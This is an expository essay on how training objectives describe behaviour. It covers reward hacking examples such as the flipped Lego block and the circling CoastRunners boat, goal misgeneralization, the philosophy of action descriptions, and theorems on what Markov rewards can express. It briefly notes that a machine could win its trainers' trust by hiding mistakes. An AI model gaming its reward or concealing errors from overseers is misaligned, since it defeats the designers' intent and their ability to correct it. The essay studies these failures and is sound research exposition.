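# Specifying actions in reward and training objectives: surface descriptions and intended outcomes

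## How a training objective describes what an agent should do

A training objective is a rule that turns an AI system's behaviour into a number, and training adjusts the system to make that number larger. Because a program or an evaluator has to compute the number, the objective describes behaviour through features they can check, such as the height of an object, a passed test or the words of a reply. This is a surface description. The designer usually cares about something further, such as a finished task or an avoided harm, which is the intended outcome. A robot arm with two Lego blocks gives a simple example of how the two can differ.

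### The Lego-stacking task

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo block and stack it on another. At one stage, the arm learned to flip the block over instead. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain that the designer wanted a red block on top of a blue one but rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Flipping the block raised that face and was easier than lifting the block and placing it accurately.

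In the original account, the reward had several parts, and Popov and colleagues trace the flip to the part for grasping, which the program calculated from the wrong reference point on the block. In the published version, the agent receives the grasping reward whenever the block is at least 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that only a gripped block could be that high. Whether that is true depends on which point of the block the program measures. The finished policies stacked the blocks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions, so the flip was a mistake the team caught during development.

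The task contains all the basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the start of an online introduction to the field, gives the standard definitions, which apply to the arm as follows:

- The state is a complete description of the world at one moment: here, the positions and speeds of the joints and the positions and orientations of the two blocks.
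- An action is what the agent does at one step: here, nine numbers that set the velocities of six arm joints and three fingers.
- A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run: here, 150 steps of 50 milliseconds each, or 7.5 seconds.
- A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, given what it observes: here, a neural network.
- A reward function gives a number to each step, based on the state, the action, the state that follows, or some combination of these.
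- The return is the total reward over a trajectory, often with later rewards counting for less.

Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory of $T$ steps, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward function. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Only $r$ represents the designer's goal of a stack of blocks. If $r$ measures the wrong face of the block, nothing else in the formula corrects the error.

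### Where a description can attach

A designer who wants a stack of two blocks can describe the movements, the result, the run as a whole, or something a model writes. The table shows the Lego task described in each of these ways, with a behaviour that would still earn the reward.

| What the reward describes | The Lego task in that form | What would still score well |
|---|---|---|
| The action taken | Pay for joint velocities close to those of a recorded stacking movement | The same movement when the blue block is two centimetres to the left |
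| The resulting state | Pay while the red block is upright and its bottom face lines up with the blue block's top face | A stack that the arm reached by shoving the blue block across the table |
| The whole trajectory | Pay once, at the end, if the arm gripped, lifted and placed the red block in that order and the blue block stayed put | A placement so loose that the stack falls a second after the run ends |
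| The text a model writes | Pay if a written report of the run places the red block on the blue one | A false report |

The state version is close to one that Krakovna and colleagues propose. They note that the original reward didn't require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, or its bottom face to line up with the top face of the blue block. They add that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions, even in a task with only two objects.

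Rewarding only the finished stack avoids having to describe the intermediate steps, but the reward can be too rare to learn from. Popov and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for stacked blocks and 0 otherwise, and from the ordinary starting position the arm learned nothing because random movements almost never produced a stack. They then rewarded intermediate stages as well, giving 0.125 for reaching the first block, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it, plus small amounts that rose smoothly as the arm got closer. These additional rewards, called shaping rewards, made the task learnable, but each one added a description that could be wrong.

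One fault of this sort did not involve reference points. In some runs the agent held on to the block and never stacked it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. At the published values, and ignoring the discount, holding the block up for a whole run would earn at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5, while the policies that stacked reliably averaged more than 100. Stacking therefore earned more even under the reward as written, but in these runs the agent had not learned to get past the gap between the two rewards.

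The team could also avoid most of the extra descriptions by starting runs at points along the path of an arm that could already do the task. The plain reward for a finished stack was then enough, and the agents learned within a million steps. This only moves the designer's knowledge from the reward into the starting positions, and it requires a person or an earlier policy that can do at least part of the job.

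### Rewards for language models

Language models fit a shorter version of the same scheme. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the prompt is the state, the model's entire reply is the action, and one prompt with one reply makes a complete run. The reward usually applies to the reply as a whole, so a single number has to cover its facts, tone and length.

That number generally comes from human comparisons, automatic checks or model graders. With human comparisons, people choose the better of two replies, and a separate reward model learns to score replies so that the preferred ones come out higher. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1; a lead of one point means a probability of about 73%. In mathematics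 and programming, a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run tests on the code, which gives a verifiable reward. For open-ended work, another language model can grade the reply against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The reward in *RubricArmor* (2026) is the fraction of criteria that the grader marks as passed:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}v(x,y,c_i)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply, $m$ is the number of criteria, and $v$ is 1 if the reply passes criterion $c_i$ and 0 if it fails. A reply that passes four of five criteria scores 0.8, even if the one it fails is the one the user needed.

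Each source of reward has a weakness. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) observes that preference models work on almost any task but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need a result that a program can check. Rubrics can cover tasks with no single right answer, but according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), they depend strongly on the grader's quality.

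Developers often combine descriptions of text and actions in one reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a reward for an agent that looks up sources and writes reports. The largest part is a rubric score for the text from a model grader. Smaller parts reward two other features of the text, the right output format and good citations, and one kind of action, enough use of the search tools. An agent could in principle earn the search reward with searches that contribute nothing to the report, which is presumably one reason to keep its weight small.

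### Specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many researchers call it reward hacking. Besides the flipped block, the usual example involves a boat.

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that an agent trained on the score found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored about 20% more on average than human players. The researchers had used the game's own score and assumed that a high score would go with finishing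 the race, as it presumably does for most people who play. This was a different kind of mistake from the slip with the Lego block.

In both cases the reward was based on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome. Proxies often work well, as OpenAI also points out, and hardly any training could happen without them.

Nothing in the behaviour itself marks it as gaming. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. That move surprised human experts and helped to decide the game. Both were unexpected ways to score well on the objective as written, but people admire the Go move because winning really was the goal. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. They add that the flipped block is even a good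 sign for someone who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm works.

They also argue that the problem grows with ability, since a strong algorithm can find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. A harmless error in the reward may therefore start to matter as algorithms improve. Recent surveys still report the problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls specification gaming very common across many types of AI system, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now exploit loopholes in evaluators' tests more often.

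Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three kinds of specification in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy given to the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does. For the Lego arm, these are stacking the blocks, raising a block's bottom face, and flipping the block over.

In specification gaming, the reward as designed differs from the ideal. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that happened to fit its training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It learned to do so by following an expert partner. When a new partner led it through the wrong order, it kept following and its score fell below zero.

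A flipped block is easy to see, but Rudner and Toner worry more about errors that stay hidden in testing. Their example is a tool Amazon built to rate job applicants. Amazon trained the tool on the résumés of people it had hired, so the tool rated similar applicants highly. It marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and the engineers took several months to notice.

### What "intended" can mean

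All these definitions depend on the word "intended". Its meaning is obvious with Lego blocks, but less obvious for a system that serves many people with different aims. Philosophers who write on AI alignment distinguish several things the word could mean. Suppose someone tells an AI assistant to get them 10,000 more followers on social media by Friday.

An assistant aligned with instructions does what the words ask, so it could meet a request for 10,000 followers by buying fake accounts. King Midas had the same problem when his wish for gold was granted literally. An assistant aligned with intentions works out that the person meant real readers, which requires a good grasp of language and of the customs that fill in what people leave unsaid. Alignment with intentions offers no protection when the person wants to do something foolish or cruel.

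Preferences can be revealed or informed. Revealed preferences are those a person's behaviour shows. If someone spends every evening in online quarrels, an assistant might infer a taste for quarrels and arrange more of them. Many different goals could explain the same choices, and behaviour gives little guidance for emergencies, which people seldom face. People also choose things that hurt them, want things that hurt others, and learn to expect little when they have never had much. Informed preferences are what a person would want if they knew the facts and reasoned well. Using these preferences avoids some of the mistakes, but someone has to decide how to correct people's actual choices, and a well-informed person can still want to do harm.

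The gap between what people choose and what is good for them already matters in practice. Rudner and Toner describe social media platforms whose systems learned to keep users engaged and, for some users, did this most effectively by showing extremist content. Clicks and viewing time reflect revealed preferences fairly well, but are a much poorer measure of interests, meaning whatever makes a person's life go well, such as health, security, education and friendships. An assistant aligned with interests might suggest that its user spend less time online. People agree more than one might expect on the main things that make a life good. But stealing can be in someone's interest, and different people's interests conflict, so aligning an assistant with interests also requires a rule for deciding whose interests give way.

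The last candidate is values, meaning that the assistant does what it morally ought to do by the standards of a person or a society. It would then refuse to deceive the readers its user hopes to win over, however much the user might gain. This sense can include fairness, rights, and the claims of animals or people not yet born, which the other candidates tend to leave out. But reasonable people will continue to disagree about whose values count. One response is to look for principles that people with different beliefs could each accept for their own reasons, instead of searching for the single true moral theory.

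What counts as a failure depends on which of these senses is used. Krakovna and colleagues measure behaviour against what the designer intended, which is enough for the block-stacking and boat-racing examples. An assistant that refuses to buy the fake accounts fails when judged by its instructions but succeeds when judged by values, and a reward function has to give that refusal a single number.

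## Why one act has many descriptions

An assistant that refuses to buy fake followers is declining a request and also declining to deceive the public. Both descriptions are true, and people who disagree about whether the refusal was right may still agree about what happened. Philosophers of action have studied such cases since the 1950s, asking which true descriptions of an act matter in deciding whether someone did it intentionally and which matter in deciding whether it was wrong.

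### The pump and the light switch

The best-known example comes from *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man works the handle of a pump that supplies a house with water from a source someone has poisoned. The poison builds up slowly, and nobody notices the effects until it is too late for a cure, according to the passage quoted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*. The man is moving his arm, pumping water and poisoning the household at the same time.

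Anscombe sorts these descriptions by asking the man "Why?", in the sense that asks for his reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives his answers. He is moving his arm because he is operating a pump, he is operating it to pump water, and he is pumping water to poison the people inside, whose deaths he hopes will bring world peace. Each answer gives a description under which he acts intentionally. Other true descriptions never come up in his answers. For example, his energetic pumping may scare a squirrel. If asked why he was scaring it, he would say he hadn't known he was, so he did not scare it intentionally.

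If he had not known about the poison, he would have made the same movements and still poisoned the household, but not intentionally. Whether to blame him would then depend on whether he should have known that "poisoning the household" truly described what he was doing.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the example of a man who comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light and, without his knowing it, alerts a burglar. The man flips the switch and turns on the light intentionally, but he alerts the burglar unintentionally. Davidson still counts alerting the burglar as something the man does, because the same movement is intentional under another description. He concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature."

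Anscombe and Davidson disagreed about how much an agent must know to act intentionally. Anscombe held that people know what they are doing under every description that makes it intentional. Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies, without knowing whether the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Davidson therefore required only that the agent know what he is doing under one of the intentional descriptions, such as "making carbon copies". Philosophers still argue about the example, partly because a man who can check the copies and press again may know well enough what he is doing.

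### One act or several

Anscombe and Davidson thought the man at the pump performs one act with several descriptions. Anscombe compared these to "the author of *David Copperfield*" and "the author of *Bleak House*", which both describe Dickens. The University of Notre Dame's *Act individuation and basic acts* makes the same point with one computer that its owner can call either "the laptop" or "the computer on my desk".

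Alvin Goldman defends the opposite view in *Action and Crime* (1994), arguing that moving a finger, flipping a switch, turning on a light and alerting a burglar are four different acts. He relies on the logical principle that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Suppose Ned's piano playing puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. His playing wakes Molly, but his putting Dolly to sleep does not. If that is right, his playing and his putting Dolly to sleep are different acts.

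Goldman makes a similar argument using the word "by". The man alerts the burglar by turning on the light. If alerting the burglar were the same act as moving his finger, he would also move his finger by turning on the light, which is absurd.

Davidson had his own reason for counting one act. It makes it easy to explain why "Donald buttered the toast in the bathroom" implies "Donald buttered the toast", since both sentences report one event that was a buttering and took place in the bathroom. Goldman answers with an objection from Terence Parsons, who works on the meaning of such sentences. The man alerted the burglar with a floodlight. If alerting the burglar and flipping the switch were the same event, then he also flipped the switch with a floodlight, which is clearly false.

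An obvious objection to Goldman's view is that it produces too many acts. A man who pumps water at noon while smiling seems to have pumped three times. Goldman replies that there is only one act of the type "pumping". "Pumping at noon" is a different type, so it doesn't add another pumping. Defenders of the single act can reply that Goldman's sentences only sound false, much as it sounds wrong to say that a man married his widow, although he did marry the woman who later became his widow.

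Goldman connects the acts in a tree. A bodily movement is at the root, and each branch is something the agent does by doing what lies below it. For example, Ned plays the piano by moving his fingers, and by playing he puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly.

The number of acts matters in criminal law because the rule against double jeopardy bars trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence. Someone who drives drunk, too fast and on the wrong side of the road commits three offences with one set of movements. Someone who kills two people with one shot seems to have killed twice, which is hard to say if there was only one act. Michael Moore, the legal philosopher Goldman was answering, suggested treating "killing Jones" and "killing Long" as separate types of wrong that the one act falls under. Goldman concedes that the law sometimes needs the larger unit. One punch shouldn't be punished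 separately as battery and aggravated battery, so he lets "the same act" refer to the whole tree or its root.

The dispute over whether there is one act or a tree of acts matters less for moral judgement than one might expect, because each side can reconstruct most of what the other needs. *Rethinking Metaethics with G.E.M. Anscombe* (2025) points to a threatened contradiction when an action is good under one description and evil under another. Goldman's tree avoids the contradiction by assigning the two verdicts to different acts. He mentions a lie whose telling also blows away a mosquito. The lie is wrong and the utterance may inherit its wrongness, but frightening the mosquito does not. Yet the speaker cannot make the utterance without lying. On either view, someone still has to say which descriptions count morally.

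### Anscombe's objection to Kant

Immanuel Kant proposed a moral test that seems to need no such decision. Under this test, people should act only on a maxim, a principle of action, that they could will as a universal law. The maxim of making false promises to repay loans when short of money fails, because if everyone acted on it, lenders would stop lending and the false promises would no longer work.

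Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, objected that Kant's test of whether everyone could adopt a maxim is "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description" of the act. She wrote that Kant was so strict about lying that he never considered that a lie might have another relevant description, such as a lie told in particular circumstances. A more detailed description can change the result. Suppose a man's maxim is to lie to lenders for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. If everyone adopted it, only the few people called John Doe would lie, lenders would still trust everyone else, and the maxim would pass.

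A badly chosen description can also make an innocent act fail the universalization test. Suppose a man's maxim is "As a man, I will marry another man to share my life with him." It seems to fail, because if every man acted on it there would be far fewer children. Kantians answer that the relevant circumstance is love, and "When I love a man, I will marry him" passes. That is surely the better description, but they didn't get it from the test.

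Anscombe made the same complaint about John Stuart Mill, whose utilitarianism judges acts by their contribution to happiness. Mill thought that people should usually follow established principles and calculate consequences only when no principle applies or several conflict. Anscombe objected that almost any act can be described so that several principles apply to it.

She also argued that nobody can finish the list of relevant circumstances. If a customer orders potatoes and the grocer delivers them and sends a bill, the customer owes the grocer money. The same events might create no debt in a special context, such as a scene in a film. A rule could make an exception for films, but one can always imagine a further context that changes the meaning of that one. In normal circumstances the order, the delivery and the bill are still enough, and Anscombe did not conclude that people never know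 when they owe money.

One Kantian reply is that a maxim is the principle the agent really acts on, so a true description doesn't qualify just because someone can think of it. Onora O'Neill takes a maxim to include the circumstances, the act and the agent's purpose. A swindler called John Doe would presumably tell the same lie under another name, so his name isn't part of his maxim. This reply deals with the cynical cases and fits well with Anscombe's own question "Why?". It helps less with people who sincerely describe what they do in a flattering way. An official who thinks of himself only as "following procedure" may really be acting on that principle while he ruins someone's life.

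Christine Korsgaard's reply concerns a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Kant's critics say that the test forbids lying to him, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the answers. Korsgaard points out that this murderer must conceal his purpose, so he is lying too. The householder's maxim is to lie to a liar, and this still works when everyone adopts it, because the murderer thinks he has fooled the householder. Korsgaard accepts that the argument doesn't cover a murderer who announces his plans, and says that one should refuse to answer him. Whether the householder may lie therefore depends on whether the murderer hides his purpose, a detail that many people would leave out of the description.

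Barbara Herman holds that moral training teaches people which features of a situation matter before they apply the test. This is probably the most realistic of the replies, since people do learn that a stranger's injury matters and the colour of his coat does not. It also concedes much to Anscombe, because the training supplies the relevant descriptions, and so much of the moral judgement is made before the test begins.

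### Double effect and the closeness problem

The doctrine of double effect seems less exposed to this objection, because it relies on what the agent intended. It holds that harm is harder to justify when someone intends it than when someone merely foresees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Many people think the tactical bomber may sometimes be justified when the terror bomber would not be, even if the same number of people die.

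McMahan's *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* sets out the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's objection that the terror bomber need not intend the civilians' deaths. The plan requires only that the civilians appear dead long enough to make their government surrender. If they all came back to life after the war, the bomber would have lost nothing. On this description, the deaths are a side effect of making people look dead, and the doctrine treats both bombers alike.

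Philosophers call this the closeness problem, because the obvious answer is that looking dead in a bombed city is too close to being dead for the bomber to intend one without the other. The man at the pump could similarly say that he only wanted the people in the house to stop running the country. The problem also matters for law, because according to *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023), the doctrine is meant to ground the distinction between terror bombing and strategic bombing in humanitarian law.

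It is hard to say what "close" means. Certainty of harm can't define it, because a tactical bomber may be just as certain that people living beside the factory will die. In *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, Delaney offers a partial defence, asking how far the ordinary concept of intention can support a consistent use of the doctrine. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, changes the doctrine instead. His version counts against any choice in which the agent intends to affect someone in a way that will bring harm, whether or not the agent intends the harm itself. The terror bomber needs the bombs to affect the civilians, even if only to make them look dead, whereas the tactical bomber would be just as successful if the town were empty. Quinn thinks the terror bomber's choice is worse because it treats the victims as available for the bomber's purposes.

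Quinn's version handles the bombers well and is harder to evade by describing the goal more narrowly. But it still needs a description under which the victims are affected, and it covers much more than killing, so it also needs some account of how serious the harm is. On Goldman's tree, making people look dead and killing them would be separate acts, but someone would still have to decide which of them the bomber intended. Formal definitions of intention for machines have to deal with the same cases.

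### A Kantian test in a theorem prover

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, turned Kant's test into a program, which makes it possible to see exactly where the description comes in. Singh wrote the test in a logic of obligation and added it to Isabelle, a program that checks and searches for proofs. A maxim $M$ has three parts, following O'Neill: circumstances $C$, an act $A$ and a goal $G$. The main definitions, slightly simplified, are:

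$$\text{will}(M,s)\equiv \forall w\,(C\rightarrow A(s))$$

$$\text{effective}(M,s)\equiv \forall w\,(\text{will}(M,s)\leftrightarrow G)$$

Here $s$ is a person and $w$ ranges over possible worlds. To will a maxim is to perform the act whenever the circumstances hold. A maxim is effective if the goal comes about exactly when the person wills the maxim. If a maxim stops being effective when everyone wills it, the system classifies it as prohibited.

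Singh defines a lie as knowingly saying something false with a goal that requires someone to believe it. She assumes that if everyone says the same false thing, nobody will believe it. The goal therefore fails when everyone wills the maxim, and Isabelle proves that the lie is prohibited. The system permits a joke that involves saying something false, because its goal is amusement, which doesn't require belief. It also permits lying to the murderer at the door when Singh encodes the case in Korsgaard's way.

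These proofs are easy to inspect, which is an advantage over systems that learn moral verdicts from examples and can't explain them. Singh compared her program with the plain logic and with an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy, using eight tests drawn from moral intuition and the philosophical literature. Her program passed all eight, Kroy's formalization passed two, and the plain logic passed none. The tests check, for example, whether obligations can contradict each other. They don't check whether the program can find the right maxim for a situation, because a person has to write the maxim.

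Singh acknowledges that the program would wrongly pass the John Doe maxim, and that the difficulty of deciding which circumstances are relevant is a limitation of the system. The program does reject maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." Singh found that the logic became inconsistent without this condition. The condition doesn't exclude the John Doe maxim, because being named John Doe includes neither the act of lying nor the goal of getting money.

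Singh's example of a practical use is a drone that has to decide whether to bomb a weapons factory. Something has to turn the situation into a maxim, such as bombing a factory next to a hospital, in wartime, to bring the war to an early end. If the words "next to a hospital" were missing, Isabelle's proof would be just as valid, but it would be about a different maxim and would not reveal the omission. Singh suggests that future systems might use rules of thumb for "moral closeness" or learn to write maxims from data. Learning seems more practical, but then the most important moral judgement would come from a learned component, and Singh turned to a theorem prover because such components are opaque.

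### Rules and their unintended readings

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that a list of the relevant circumstances would not solve the problem. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work for the claim that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. Someone who follows a rule has to interpret it, and a second rule that explains how to interpret the first also needs interpretation, and so on without end. A capable machine may therefore find a reading of its instructions that fits the words but that its designers would reject. They call this the interpretation problem and add that the danger grows with the machine's power to affect the world.

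Badea and Artus's main example is the flying wedge, an early American football tactic in which players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule forbade it, but it was dangerous and made the game dull, so the sport banned it. Badea and Artus infer that people judge rules by values outside the rules, such as skill and flair, and may not notice these values until something threatens them.

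The example shows a different problem from the regress. The players who formed the wedge understood the rules and found a permitted tactic that nobody wanted. Similarly, in the case of the flipped Lego block, the program calculated the reward in exactly one way, but the designers had asked for the wrong thing. Badea and Artus themselves class specification gaming as a mistake about goals and limits. A clear but mistaken instruction needs a different goal, rather than the clearer reading that an ambiguous one needs, and this problem would remain even if Wittgenstein were wrong about rules.

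The regress also proves less than the people who invoke it want. Wittgenstein himself went on to say that we can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what people do from case to case. Similarly, in Anscombe's grocer example, the bill normally establishes the debt even though nobody can list all the exceptions. A rule can be open to endless misreadings without any of them being likely. The regress is a strong argument against promising rules that can never go wrong, but a weaker one for thinking that rules are of little use. American football's rule-makers, for example, dealt with the flying wedge by adding a rule.

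Badea and Artus propose to build machines around values such as honesty, which many actions can express. In this approach, which they call "Show, not Tell", the machine would rank these values above its practical goals and give reasons for its choices, and its makers would keep adjusting it in response to what it did. They concede that a program still has to represent the values somehow, so the interpretation problem returns. To limit it, they suggest values that depend on people's reactions, such as being trusted by the machine's trainers, so that the machine doesn't have to understand trust in the abstract.

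This makes the value measurable but also turns it into a proxy. A machine can gain its trainers' trust by being reliable or by hiding its mistakes, and both score the same if the trainers never find out. "Being trusted" and "deserving trust" therefore describe the same conduct only as long as the trainers can tell the difference. Badea and Artus also recommend giving a machine no more power to act than its moral reasoning can handle, perhaps starting with one that only advises. That precaution is easier to defend because it limits the damage if the machine misinterprets a value, without requiring anyone to predict the misinterpretation.

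## What a reward function can express and when a proxy is safe to optimise

A designer who has decided which descriptions of an act matter, and who knows exactly which behaviour would be acceptable, still has to turn that knowledge into a reward function. This can fail in two ways. The reward function may be of a kind that cannot pick out the acceptable behaviour, or the designer may settle for a simpler proxy and training may find behaviour that raises the proxy while lowering what the designer cares about. Researchers have proved theorems about both problems, mostly for small environments with a finite number of states and actions.

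### A task that no simple reward fits

Much of reinforcement learning relies on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this hypothesis by separating the task from the reward. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who responds only to reward. Alice's task can be a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses that task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return than every unacceptable one.

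Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). Abel and colleagues proved that some sets of acceptable policies cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

A cleaning robot can illustrate their main example, which has two states and two actions. The robot moves back and forth between two rooms, starting in room 1, and can vacuum or mop in each. The designer wants it to vacuum either room and mop the other. If the robot always does the same thing in the same room, there are four possible policies: VM (vacuum room 1 and mop room 2), MV, VV and MM. The designer accepts VM and MV and rejects VV and MM.

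Suppose that on each round the designer pays 3 for vacuuming room 1, 2 for mopping room 2, and nothing for anything else. VM earns 5, but MV earns 0, which is less than VV (3) or MM (2). Other payments don't help, because the two good policies between them collect each of the four possible payments once, and so do the two bad ones. Here the good pair earns 5 + 0 and the bad pair earns 3 + 2. With discounting, the general version is:

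$$V(\text{VM})+V(\text{MV})=\alpha\,[r_1(\text{V})+r_1(\text{M})]+\beta\,[r_2(\text{V})+r_2(\text{M})]=V(\text{VV})+V(\text{MM})$$

Here $V$ is a policy's return, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards in the two rooms, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the total discounted weights of the visits to each room. If both good policies had higher returns than both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible.

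This proof assumes that the robot alternates between the rooms whatever it does. Abel and colleagues show that no reward function can express the task even if the designer can also choose the discount factor or how actions move the agent between states. This is because an agent can always get from a worse policy to the best one by changing its action in one state at a time, without its return ever falling. VM and MV differ in both rooms, so an agent switching from one to the other must pass through VV or MM, and that bad policy would score at least as well as the good policy the agent started with.

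A more natural task with the same problem is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward ranks exactly those four above all others. Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues wrote an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, and ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be in may have no suitable reward to give it.

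The problem disappears if the designer has a single deterministic policy in mind. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any such policy there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. For example, the designer could give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. But this requires knowing the right action in every state, and a designer who knew that would have little need for reinforcement learning. This reward also treats all departures from the policy alike, so a cleaning robot gets the same reward for mopping the wrong room as for flooding it. Training seldom finds the best possible policy in a complex environment, so Skalse and Abate think a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

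### When preferences fit a sum of rewards

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replied by working out exactly what a designer's preferences must be like for a reward to express them. Two of them, Abel and Dabney, had also worked on the earlier result. They start from preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Their first four conditions are the classic axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

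- Completeness: the designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third option doesn't change which of the two is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

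Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function $u$, which gives each history a number, and the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A reward then follows almost for free. The reward for a new step $t$ after a history $h$ is simply the amount by which it raises utility:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

In the two-room example, the robot could receive this reward for mopping just after it has vacuumed. But computing the reward may require remembering everything that has happened. With two possible actions at each step, 20 steps allow more than a million sequences of actions. Abel and colleagues had set such rewards aside partly for this reason.

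For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the designer's preference between them by some factor from 0 to 1. An earlier step may therefore weaken a preference about what comes later, but it can never reverse one or create one. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward and a discount factor, which may vary from step to step, represent them:

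$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The designer's preferences in the cleaning task violate the fifth axiom. The designer wants the robot to mop room 2 if it vacuumed room 1, and to vacuum room 2 if it mopped room 1. Whichever action the designer prefers for room 2 alone, one of the two actions in room 1 reverses that preference.

The usual fix is to add information to the state. If the state includes what the robot did in the previous room, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot does something different this time, and the reward is Markov again. So the theorem by Abel and colleagues applies to rewards for a fixed description of the state, and a designer who can add to that description can avoid the limit. But the designer then has to know which parts of the past matter, much as someone applying Kant's test had to choose the relevant circumstances. The limit is often less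 serious for language models, because a reward for a whole reply can already depend on everything in it. It matters more for agents that receive rewards at many separate steps.

Enlarging the state doesn't help with preferences that break the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues mention the view that justice and mercy are incomparable, which would violate completeness. They also discuss a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its owner wants the fastest service subject to a fixed limit on expected harm, those preferences can violate both independence and continuity.

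Skalse and Abate prove a related result for tasks with several rewards, one for each thing the designer cares about. A single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. This excludes putting safety strictly first and using punctuality only to break ties. If punctuality has any weight, the taxi can gain enough punctuality to outweigh a sufficiently small loss of safety. A very large weight on safety might still rank the right policy first, but it would misrank some of the policies below it.

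They find similar limits for caution about risk and for what they call modal tasks. A cautious designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns a reward of 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Markov rewards cannot express most preferences of this sort. A modal task, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state", concerns what the agent could have done as well as what it did. This is a problem for AI safety because many of the things people want from a powerful system, such as leaving its actions reversible, have this form.

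### Describing the whole run

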